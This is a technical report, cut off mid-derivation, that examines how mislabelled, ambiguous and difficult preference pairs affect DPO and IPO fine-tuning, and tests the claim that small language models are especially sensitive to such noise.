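# How noisy preference pairs affect the fine-tuning of small language models

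## The claim about small models and the terms needed to judge it

Preference fine-tuning is a training stage in which a language model learns from comparisons. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two answers, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Crowd workers or other language models supply the labels, and both make mistakes. In widely used datasets, a fifth or more of the labels may disagree with a careful judge's choice. Researchers call pairs with such labels noisy. They have not yet settled how much harm noisy pairs do, or whether they harm small models more than large ones.

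In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) compared several training objectives on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT) did slightly better than the standard objective, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), and they confidently attributed this to the model's small size. They wrote that a small model is "particularly sensitive to optimization noise" because of its limited capacity. DPO adjusts the model pair by pair, so a pair whose answers barely differ can shift it in an arbitrary direction, and a small model has too few layers and attention heads to average out such shifts. AOT sorts the rewards of a whole batch of answers and compares the sorted lists, which they say smooths training.

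That explanation contains three claims, and any of them could fail while the others held:

1. Small models overfit bad pairs. They absorb the wrong labels more than large models do, and answer new prompts worse for it.
2. Noisy gradients move small models more. The gradient sets the direction of each training update, and gradient noise is the variation of that update from one batch of pairs to another.
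3. An objective that compares whole distributions of answers reduces both effects.

Yao and colleagues trained models of one size and did not vary the noise in their data. Their results therefore cannot show that small models overfit more than large ones, or that noisy gradients change small models' weights more.

"Small" has no agreed boundary. Here it means fewer than about three billion parameters; Yao and colleagues had models under one billion in mind. People fine-tune such models when cost, computing power or privacy rules out a larger one, or when answers must come quickly or on the user's own device. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with half a billion parameters takes up about one gigabyte, while one with seventy billion takes up about 140. Training a small model also takes little computing power; each model in the AOT comparison took about eight hours on a single cloud machine.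 This makes small models convenient for research on noise, because experiments are easier to repeat. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, added controlled amounts of noise to the training pairs of a 770-million-parameter model and repeated their experiments five to ten times.

### How a model learns from pairs

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). Training on preferences usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Developers freeze one copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model π₀, and train another copy on the preference pairs.

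To turn "this answer is better than that one" into something a model can learn from, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y). The probability that a judge picks answer y⁺ over answer y⁻ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

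When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Judges will therefore sometimes disagree even if they follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, since each will pick the worse answer 27% of the time when the lead is one point.

Older pipelines fit a separate reward model to the pairs. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high rewards, with a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for drifting away from the reference model. DPO does without the separate reward model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation, which starts from the fact that the model that best balances reward against penalty has a known form:

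π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities of all answers to x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Only probabilities that a language model can compute remain. DPO puts the model in training, π, in the place of the ideal π\* and adjusts it to make the observed labels as likely as possible. For a single pair, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

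L = −log σ( β log [ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log [ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model π₀. The implicit reward of an answer is β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ], which is positive if training has made the answer more probable than under the reference model. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and the loss is −log σ(margin).

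Training begins with two identical copies of the model, so every margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some steps, the chosen answer has twice its original probability and the rejected answer has half its original probability. The margin is now 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), or about 0.14, and the loss has fallen to 0.63. The loss keeps falling as the margin widens, but it never reaches zero.

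The formula doesn't account for how sure the judges were. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that standard DPO treats a pair the same whether five annotators voted 3 to 2 or 5 to 0. The loss also doesn't check whether the label is correct, so if someone swaps y⁺ and y⁻ in the data, DPO trains the model in the opposite direction.

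### Flipped, ambiguous and difficult pairs

A flipped pair is a preference pair whose label is the reverse of the true preference. For example, a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and a hurried labeller marks Sydney as chosen over Canberra. Real data contain such pairs. *RE-PO* (2025) reproduces one in which the prompt asked for only a single number between 1 and 14, but the chosen answer gave the right number followed by a long series of unrelated and partly false examples.

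A preference pair is ambiguous when competent judges would split over which answer is better. For example, a prompt might ask for a name for a grey cat, with "Ash" and "Smoky" as the answers. The label on such a pair reflects little more than one person's taste on one day.

A difficult pair is one that a given model learns to order correctly only slowly, or not at all. Suppose a prompt asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and travels for 2 hours and 35 minutes. One worked answer reaches 12:15, and another, equally fluent, reaches 12:05. The label correctly marks 12:15 as better, but a model that cannot do the sum has no basis for ranking the two. The same pair may be easy for a larger model.

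If ten more judges labelled these pairs, they would overturn the label on the capital, split over the cat and confirm the label on the train. A flipped pair needs correcting or deleting, and an ambiguous one should get little weight. A difficult pair with a correct label is worth keeping, since it may contain what the model has yet to learn. The distinction matters when comparing model sizes. A small model will probably find more pairs difficult than a large one does in the same dataset, even if every label is right, so its lack of skill can be mistaken for sensitivity to noise.

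The categories overlap. A flipped pair is often also difficult, because a competent model initially ranks the other answer higher. Ambiguous pairs are also more likely to be flipped. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) simulates this by setting the chance of a flipped label to the smaller of the two answers' rewards divided by their sum. A pair with rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 is flipped 25% of the time, and a pair with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 about 45% of the time.

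Researchers have used "noise" for all of this and more. Gao and colleagues count a pair as noisy when its label disagrees with a "gold" reward model, whatever the cause. Huang and colleagues focus mainly on disagreement among annotators, which suggests that a pair is ambiguous. In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) mean systematic bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Adding judges who share that bias would only confirm the wrong label. The "difficult" comparisons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) are those that people find hard, so they are ambiguous pairs in this report's terms.

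The same looseness affects the claim about small models. Yao and colleagues use "hard", "ambiguous" and "noisy" almost interchangeably. They praise their own loss, which stops training on an answer once its implicit reward has moved far enough, for concentrating training on "truly ambiguous pairs". They also praise AOT for keeping the model from overfitting to ambiguous pairs. It is hard to see how both can be virtues if "ambiguous" means that the label is nearly random. Concentrating on the remaining pairs makes sense if they are difficult but correctly labelled, whereas avoiding overfitting to them makes sense if their labels are arbitrary.

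In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared ways of cleaning preference data and found that treating every suspect pair as flipped can make the trained model much worse. In one method, six reward models voted on each pair, and the pair counted as unreliable if most of them scored the rejected answer higher. Yeh and Li then either deleted the unreliable pairs or reversed their labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the original pairs received an average score of 6.32 from a separate reward model. Deletion raised the score to 8.48 and reversal lowered it to 3.18. When they read 50 of the unreliable pairs from another dataset, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, and some were correctly labelled.

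### How many labels are wrong

The noise rate is the share of pairs whose label disagrees with the true preference. Since nobody observes the true preference directly, published rates measure disagreement with some stand-in for it, such as an expert's judgement. Gao and colleagues compiled these figures from earlier papers:

| Source of labels | Dataset | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | MT-Bench (chat questions) | 19–37% |
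| AI feedback | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| AI feedback | Chatbot Arena (chat) | 22–36% |
| AI feedback | TL;DR (summaries) | 22% |
| AI feedback | Anthropic-HH (helpful and harmless chat) | about 28–30% |
| AI feedback | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward models | TL;DR | 21–27% |
| Reward models | Stanford Human Preferences | 26% |
| Reward models | WebGPT (question answering) | 35% |
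| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |

Small differences between rows mean little because the papers used different stand-ins. In several of the AI feedback and reward model rows, the stand-in is itself a human label, so part of the "noise" in those rows is human error.

Relabelling gives a more direct estimate of the noise. For *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three experienced members of their laboratory rejudge 160 pairs from Anthropic-HH, with the added options "both are good" and "both are bad". By majority vote, the originally rejected answer was better in 25% of the pairs, and both answers were bad in another 25%. However, the three agreed only moderately (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), so some of the apparent reversals must be ambiguous pairs. The researchers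 attributed most of the low agreement to differing thresholds, differing criteria and the subjectivity of the question. Yeh and Li offer a rougher, indirect estimate, based on how many pairs had to be removed for models to do best. This was generally 20 to 30%, though it varied and was as low as 10% for one filter on one dataset.

Other studies report how often judges agree, which has to be converted into an error rate. Two judges can disagree because either of them made a mistake. If each errs independently with probability e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its labellers agreed about 73% of the time. On this assumption, each labeller's error rate was 16%, lower than the 27% rate of disagreement.

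People do not fully agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged answers to their own questions and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons, which converts to an error rate of 20%. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, but only 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change, but one would expect people to be less consistent on close pairs. The human judges in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed just 56% of the time when comparing pairs of arguments, and at that level it makes little sense to speak of errors.

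Effort can reduce the share of ambiguous comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, but on about 95% of those they had discussed together. Replacing people with AI labellers also raises agreement. In *TaP* (2025), different language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of 300 prompts, well above the human level. This is less reassuring, because models can share a bias, and uniform labels hide ambiguity without removing it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which studies text classification, not answer ranking, compared 13 models with a human coder. Average agreement was about 0.89 on texts where two humans agreed and 0.66 on texts where they did not.

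There is still no good count of flipped pairs in the strict sense. Yeh and Li explain that preference data have no ground truth, so they could measure whether cleaning improved a model but not how many of the discarded labels were wrong.

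## What a wrong or ambiguous pair does to a training step

The gradient sets the direction of each training step. It is a vector of the rates at which the loss changes with each parameter. Training averages the gradient over a batch of pairs, so the harm one bad pair does in a step depends on its own gradient, which has a short formula in DPO.

### The gradient of a single pair

The loss for a pair with margin m is −log σ(m). The slope of σ at m is σ(m)·(1 − σ(m)), and 1 − σ(m) equals σ(−m). As *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out, the chain rule then gives

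∇L = −[ σ(m) · σ(−m) / σ(m) ] · ∇m = −σ(−m) · ∇m

The reference model never changes, so its probabilities drop out of ∇m:

∇m = β [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

This vector, v, has one entry per parameter and points in the direction that raises the margin fastest. Training subtracts the gradient of the loss, so the pair moves the model's parameters by σ(−m)·v times the learning rate (the constant that scales each step).

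The weight σ(−m) lies between 0 and 1. Every pair starts with a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 for a pair that the model has learned to order with a margin of 2, and rises to 0.88 for a pair with a margin of −2. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the method, presents this as a strength because it concentrates training on the pairs that the implicit rewards still order wrongly. The paper also reports that a version without the weight could make the language model degenerate. But the weight depends only on the margin, so a flipped pair and a correctly labelled difficult pair get the same weight if both have a margin of −2.

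Because the margin is only a difference, it can also grow when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls more. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* notes that this sometimes happens in DPO and may make other text more likely. A flipped pair may therefore do harm without teaching the model to give the worse answer, by making the better answer less likely and some third answer more likely.

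### What changes when the label flips

Take a correctly labelled pair with margin m and vector v, and swap its labels. The margin becomes −m and the vector becomes −v. With the correct label the pair moved the model by σ(−m)·v, and with the flipped label it moves the model by −σ(m)·v. The difference is

σ(−m)·v + σ(m)·v = v

because σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to one. A flip therefore costs one full v, whatever the margin was. Early in training, half of that cost is a lost push in the right direction and half is a push in the wrong one. Once the model orders the pair confidently, almost all of it is a push in the wrong direction.

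*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this identity to defend against deliberate label flips. The paper works mainly with log-linear models, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a normalizing constant. In such a model, v is β times the difference between the two answers' features and stays the same throughout training, so one can calculate in advance how much damage flipping each pair would do. One of the paper's defences discards the pairs whose flips could do the most damage. In a neural network, the identity still holds at every step, but v changes as the parameters do.

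Now suppose that a dataset contains many similar pairs, all with the same v and the same margin under the correct label, and that a share ε of them are flipped. The average step is v multiplied by

(1 − ε) · σ(−m) − ε · σ(m) = σ(−m) − ε

so flips subtract a constant amount from a push that weakens as the margin grows.

| Margin under the correct label | Weight of a correct pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Average push with 20% flips |
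|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | +0.07 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.15 |

At the start, flipping 20% of the pairs only slows training to 60% of its normal speed. At a margin of 2, the correct pairs contribute 0.8 × 0.12, or about 0.10, toward raising the margin, and the flipped pairs contribute 0.2 × 0.88, or about 0.18, toward lowering it. The flipped pairs now outweigh the correct ones, so the margin falls until the two sides balance, which happens when e^m = 4, at a margin of ln 4, or about 1.39.

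Whether a real run gets that far depends on β and on how long the run lasts. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1.39 means that the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has changed by a factor of about a million. If both answers are 200 tokens long, this only requires each token of the chosen answer to become about 3.5% more probable and each token of the rejected answer about 3.5% less. A short run with a low learning rate may stop well before this point, and then random flips will mostly have slowed it down.

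### The best margin that noisy labels allow

The calculation above treated every unflipped label as certain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, though, a careful judge picks the better answer only with some probability p. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, add noise to this by assuming that each label is then reversed with probability ε. The share of labels that favour the better answer becomes

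q = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

With many labels on the same pair, the average loss is −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m). Its slope with respect to m is σ(m) − q, which is zero at

m\* = ln [ q / (1 − q) ]

For p = 0.9 and clean labels, the best attainable margin is ln 9, or 2.20. With 20% of the labels flipped, q drops to 0.74 and the best attainable margin drops to 1.05.

Random flips multiply the distance between p and one half by 1 − 2ε, so the better answer stays ahead as long as ε is below one half. But they shrink the margins and make strong preferences harder to tell apart. A preference of 0.99 should produce a margin of 4.60, but with 20% flips the best margin is 1.35, not much above the 1.05 for a preference of 0.9 at the same flip rate. Weak preferences lose proportionally less of their margin, which falls from 0.41 to 0.24 at p = 0.6.

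For any one value of p, this is the same as training on clean labels with a larger β, which would also keep the model closer to the reference model. Lowering β could undo the effect for that value, but no single β could undo it for both strong and weak preferences.

The analysis here assumes that labels are flipped at random. Under a systematic bias, such as the preference for longer answers that Afzali and colleagues describe, ε can exceed one half among the affected pairs, which makes the best margin negative.

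### When each pair appears only once

The margin has a ceiling because contradictory labels act on it. But in many preference datasets, each pair appears once, with one label. The observed share q is then 1 for that pair, however divided opinion is, and −log σ(m) has no minimum because it keeps falling as the margin grows.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) based their criticism of DPO on this point in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If one answer always beats another, the gap between their rewards under the Bradley-Terry model is infinite. The best policy under DPO then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, however heavy the penalty for leaving the reference model. Small samples can have the same effect even when the true preference is weaker. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three judges will all pick it 51% of the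 time, and with only one judge, one of the answers always gets every vote.

A model that can set the margin of each pair separately will therefore push all the margins up without limit, including those of the flipped pairs. If 20% of its training pairs are flipped, it ends up with the wrong order on all of those. The margins grow slowly because the weight shrinks roughly as e^(−m), so each further unit of margin takes almost three times as many steps as the last. This is why stopping early helps, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge. They also suggest that older pipelines had some accidental protection, which DPO lost by removing the separate reward model. That model usually failed to fit such all-or-nothing labels fully, which kept its rewards finite.

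Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), gives each pair a finite target. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, writes the loss as

L = (m − ½)²

Under IPO, a pair contributes nothing to the gradient when its margin is one half, and if the margin goes higher, the gradient lowers it. In a simulated problem with a few possible actions, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that DPO could overfit where IPO did not.

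A finite target limits how far the model follows a wrong label, but a flipped pair that appears once still pulls the margin, measured in the direction of the correct label, toward −½. If a fraction ε of labels are flipped and flipped and correct labels act on the same margin, the average loss is lowest at a margin of ½ − ε, so 20% flips reduce the best margin from 0.5 to 0.3. Flips therefore shrink the best margin by a factor of 1 − 2ε, the same factor by which they pull the label shares toward one half. IPO also leaves DPO's other problem unsolved. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both methods control the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, but not how far each answer's own probability moves from the reference model.

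### Labels decided by a coin toss

An ambiguous pair has no correct order to reverse. Take the two names for a grey cat, let m be the margin when "Ash" is the chosen answer, and suppose that labellers pick at random. A label for "Ash" moves the model by σ(−m)·v and a label for "Smoky" by −σ(m)·v. The average of the two is

( ½ − σ(m) ) · v

which is zero when the model is indifferent and otherwise pushes it back toward indifference. On average, then, coin-toss labels teach the model nothing false.

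At the start of training, a single random label pushes the model by half of v in one direction or the other, as hard as a correct label would on a pair with the same v. The two possible steps always differ by v, so random labelling adds a variance of ¼·|v|² at any margin, where |v| is the length of v. If one of the two labels has probability q, the variance is q(1 − q)·|v|².

Flips therefore make the average step smaller and individual steps more variable. For a pair with p = 0.9, 20% flips cut the average first step from 0.40v to 0.24v and raise the variance from 0.09·|v|² to 0.19·|v|². If the labels were the only source of variation, training would need about six times as many such pairs to get an equally reliable direction. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar factor, ε(1 − ε), in the variance of a loss they had corrected for flips. Correcting the average does not remove the variance,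 though larger batches average out more of it.

The effects of arbitrary labels cancel only across different pairs. A labeller chooses once for each pair, so a second pass through the data pushes the model in the same direction again. Over several passes, a flexible model can memorize an arbitrary label as though it were a real preference.

The effect of a label also depends on how differently the two answers are worded. If they are almost identical, their gradients nearly cancel, so v is short and either label has little effect. Pairs cause trouble when their answers are equally good but worded quite differently. Yao and colleagues' warning about pairs whose answers barely differ therefore applies much more to answers of similar quality than to answers with similar wording.

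### How much of a batch's gradient comes from bad pairs

In *wDPO*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for these effects in an actual training run. They trained Pythia-2.8B for three passes through PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has 26,874 training pairs about safety. At each step they measured every pair's "gradient energy", the squared length of its gradient, and calculated how much of the total came from the 30% of pairs with the most energy. This share fell at first and then rose. In the first version of the paper, they report that fewer than 30% of the pairs eventually supplied more than half of the energy, and they attribute this largely to reversed and ambiguous pairs.

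That figure is less striking than it sounds, because a top 30% chosen by energy is bound to hold more than 30% of the total. Gradients also differ in length for harmless reasons, such as how long the answers are. If the energies followed an exponential distribution, the top 30% would hold about 66% of the total. The later version of the paper, which renames the method CompassDPO, omits the figure.

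The rise during training is more informative, because it follows from the weight σ(−m). The later version proves this for a batch in which a share η of the pairs have margins of −m or lower and the rest have margins of m or higher. The energy of the first group divided by that of the second is at least

κ · [ η / (1 − η) ] · e^(2m)

where κ allows for a difference between the groups in the average squared length of v. If κ is 1 and a fifth of the pairs have negative margins, that fifth supplies at least 65% of the energy at m = 1 and 93% at m = 2. An ambiguous pair with a margin near zero has less energy than this, but still about 18 times as much as a pair with an equally long v and a margin of 2.

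The proof concerns pairs with negative margins, but these include correctly labelled pairs that are difficult for the model. To see whether most were mislabelled, Liu, Ma and colleagues examined 1,469 training pairs that their method had selected for strongly negative margins in a run with Llama-3.2-3B. A separate reward model also scored the rejected answer higher in 1,328 of them, or 90%. In that run, the method did not use margins until 30% of the training was complete. Using them from the first step on Pythia-2.8B gave clearly worse results, because many correctly labelled pairs still had negative margins.

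They also flipped up to 30% of the labels at random and trained Pythia-2.8B on the resulting data. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's answer safer than the dataset's chosen answer. The last two columns show the share of answers that another judge, MD-Judge, classified as unsafe.

| Method | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Unsafe, no added flips | Unsafe, 30% flips |
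|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| IPO | 45.3% | 42.2% | 61.7% | 68.8% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

DPO's win rate was slightly higher with 10% flips (45.1%) than with none, so differences of about a point may well be chance. IPO did no better than DPO with 30% flips, as expected if a finite target does not undo flips. CompassDPO caps the largest losses in each batch and partly reverses the labels of pairs with strongly negative margins. It stayed far ahead, but most of its lead was already there without added flips, and its win rate fell by more points than DPO's. Capping alone helped more than reversing alone. This suggests that a few very large gradients harm ordinary training, but not that wrong labels cause most of them.

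### Where model size could enter

The formulas for the weight, the harm from a flip and the best margin contain m, p, ε, β and v, but not the number of parameters. DPO gives a pair the same weight in a model with half a billion parameters as in one with seventy billion if both have the same margin on it. With the same flip rate, the best attainable margin is also the same.

Size can matter only through the vectors v, which determine how the margins develop. To a first approximation, a step on pair j changes the margin of pair i by

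learning rate × σ(−mⱼ) × (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the last term, the dot product, is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. A flipped pair does most harm to the pairs whose vectors overlap with its own. Yao and colleagues' claim would need a small model's vectors to be longer, or to overlap more harmfully, than a large model's, and nothing in the DPO loss implies either.

The first version of *wDPO* suggests that "smaller or earlier-generation" models are more sensitive to noisy pairs. On four other benchmarks, Pythia-2.8B gave unsafe answers an average of 7.7% of the time when trained with the paper's method, compared with 11.4% for the best rival method. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rates were 1.0% and 1.2%. The two models are almost the same size, so size is unlikely to explain the difference, and the Llama model had little room to improve.

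The number of parameters does appear in a theoretical result by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues. For log-linear models trained with their corrected loss, they prove that the error grows no faster than

[ 1 / (1 − 2ε) ] · √(d / n)

where d is the number of trained parameters and n the number of pairs. With 20% flips the first factor is 1.67, whatever the value of d. The bound also gets looser as d grows, so if it hints at any effect of size, it is that models with more trained parameters need more pairs to reach the same accuracy.

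## What limited capacity predicts

Limited capacity can make noisy pairs more harmful only by changing the vectors v. Yao and colleagues appeal to limited capacity in three ways, and each amounts to a separate hypothesis:

- (a) Memorisation: a small model learns the wrong labels by heart.
- (b) Noisier updates: a small model's training steps vary more from batch to batch, so it settles in a worse place.
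- (c) Easy cues: a small model cannot represent the fine distinctions between answers, so it falls back on something simple, such as length.

They use (a) and (b) to explain why AOT did well, and (c) to explain why models trained on preferences write long answers.

### Telling the hypotheses apart

Researchers could flip a known fifth of the training labels and train a small model and a large one on the result. They could then measure how often each model ranks the flipped training pairs the way their wrong labels do, and how often it misranks new, correctly labelled pairs.

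Agreement with flipped labels is a sign of memorisation only when it exceeds the model's error rate on new pairs. Suppose a model has learned only to prefer the longer answer, and the longer answer is truly better in 60% of pairs. The model will get 40% of new pairs wrong. It will also agree with 40% of the flipped labels, because a flipped label marks the worse answer as better, and the worse answer is the longer one in 40% of pairs. A more skilled model with an error rate of 20% on new pairs would agree with about 20% of the flipped labels. The first model agrees with twice as many flipped labels as the second, but neither has memorised any.

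| Hypothesis | Small model on flipped training pairs | Small model on clean new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Memorisation | Large excess agreement with wrong labels, larger than in a big model | Accuracy falls as training makes more passes through the data |
| (b) Noisier updates | Little excess | Accuracy is lower and varies more between seeds; bigger batches help |
| (c) Easy cues | Little excess; agreement depends on which answer is longer | Accuracy is low even after training on clean labels, mainly where the better answer is shorter |

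Under (c), the small model does worse than the large one at every noise rate. That alone does not make it more sensitive to noise, which would mean that the same added flips reduce its accuracy more than the large model's.

### Memorising wrong labels

Networks can learn labels that follow no rule. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), Song and Ye gave random labels to small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and trained them until they got 99% of the labels right. So a model can memorise flipped pairs, but hypothesis (a) also requires small models to do this more than large ones.

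In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated the limit on how much a model can store. They trained models with roughly 0.1 to 20 million parameters on random strings of tokens, which contain nothing to learn except the strings themselves. They then calculated how many fewer bits it would take to encode the strings with each trained model than without it. As the training set grew, the savings rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

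A preference label picks one of two answers, so it carries at most one bit, and the labels of 60,000 pairs carry at most 60,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with half a billion parameters can hold about 1.8 billion bits, or 30,000 times as much. A model that already orders the pairs correctly only has to store which labels are flipped, which takes about 43,000 bits if 20% of them are.

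The figure of 1.8 billion bits is extrapolated from much smaller models, and a fine-tuned model has already used its parameters to store what it learned in pre-training. Neither point matters much, because the margin is so wide. Song and Ye estimated only 0.785 bits per parameter for their models, which would still give about 6,500 times the capacity the labels need. The smallest model that Morris and colleagues tested had about 80,000 parameters and stored 339,000 bits, more than five times what the labels need.

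Storing the answers in full would take more space. At 200 tokens per answer, 60,000 pairs contain 24 million tokens. Even at ten bits per token, that is 240 million bits, less than a seventh of the estimated capacity. Morris and colleagues found that models got worse at predicting new text as the information in the training set approached their capacity, and better again once it exceeded it. A typical preference dataset is too small to bring a model with half a billion parameters near that point, so this effect should not put small models of that size at a disadvantage to larger ones.

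Since both models have spare capacity, the important factor is how quickly they memorise. Preference training usually lasts only a few passes through the data. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) reports that larger language models start memorising more slowly but need fewer passes to memorise 90% of their training text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that larger models also reproduce more of their training text word for word.

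Song and Ye's results suggest why. The number of passes their models needed to memorise random labels depended on f, the fraction of the model's capacity that the labels would fill, and was roughly

12 · e^(11.1 f)

The formula gives about 15 passes when f is 0.02 and about 3,100 when f is 0.5. A larger model has a smaller f on the same data, so it memorises faster. For 60,000 preference labels and half a billion parameters, though, f is about 0.00015, far below the tested range. If the formula held there, using any larger model would reduce the number of passes by less than 0.2%.

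Song and Ye also trained their models on arithmetic problems, which follow a rule. Extra parameters sped up memorising more than they sped up learning the rule. Many of the smaller models therefore learned the rule first, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the answers, while larger ones often memorised first. The parallel with preference pairs is loose, since the models were tiny and the arithmetic contained no wrong answers. Still, the evidence on both storage and speed goes against (a), because it suggests that models with less capacity should memorise less, or at least no more.

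A weaker version of (a) might still be true. If a small model cannot learn what makes one answer better, it can fit the label only by memorising it, whether the label is right or wrong. It might then memorise a larger share of what it fits than a large model would. But the cause would be a lack of skill, as in (c), and the effect would probably appear mainly on difficult pairs.

### Noisier updates

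The gradient of a batch is an estimate of the gradient that the whole dataset would give. To describe how good the estimate is, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, defined the gradient noise scale:

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

G is the average gradient over all examples, and tr(Σ) is the variance of the gradient from one example to another, summed over all parameters. With B examples in a batch, the estimate of G has an average squared error of tr(Σ)/B. When B equals the noise scale, this error equals the squared length of G. In the simplified theory, a training step then makes half the progress of a step without noise. The noise scale also roughly predicts the critical batch size, beyond which enlarging the batch saves few training steps.

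If (b) is right, small models should have a higher noise scale. The definition gives no reason to expect this, because the numerator and the denominator are both sums over all the parameters. McCandlish and colleagues therefore predicted that the noise scale would depend little on model size. They trained LSTMs, an older type of language model, in several sizes and found that the noise scale was about the same at the same loss. Larger models finished with a higher noise scale only because they reached a lower loss.

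In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in modern GPT-style models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens of web text. They ran each setting only once but covered 178 combinations of model size, batch size and learning rate. If anything, then, large models end up with noisier updates than small ones.

The noise scale is an imperfect guide, however. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took saved copies of two models from different points in training, continued training each with several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not make the loss worse. The noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and in the larger model the two also changed differently over the course of training. But the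 direct measurements also showed little effect of model size. In both the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents.

Other pre-training studies have reached similar conclusions. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Zhang, Morwani and colleagues trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of data. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) concludes that model size hardly changes how the number of steps needed to reach a given loss depends on batch size.

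All of these studies concern next-word prediction, and preference training could differ. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows that a critical batch size also exists in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, but defines it for one fixed model at a time. For DPO, *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that during one pass through UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, pairs that scored high on two measures of difficulty had 5.4 times the gradient variance of pairs that scored low on both. So (b) could hold indirectly, since a small model's updates may be noisier if it finds more pairs difficult. In that case, the remedy would be easier pairs or a more skilled starting model, and the gradient noise would be present even if every label were right.

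### How flips change the signal and the noise

The effect of flips on a batch is easiest to calculate if all pairs push in the same direction, so that they share one vector v. With a share ε of flipped pairs, the average push at the start of training is ½(1 − 2ε)·v, and the pushes have a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε))·|v|. Dividing the length of the first by the second gives the signal-to-noise ratio per pair:

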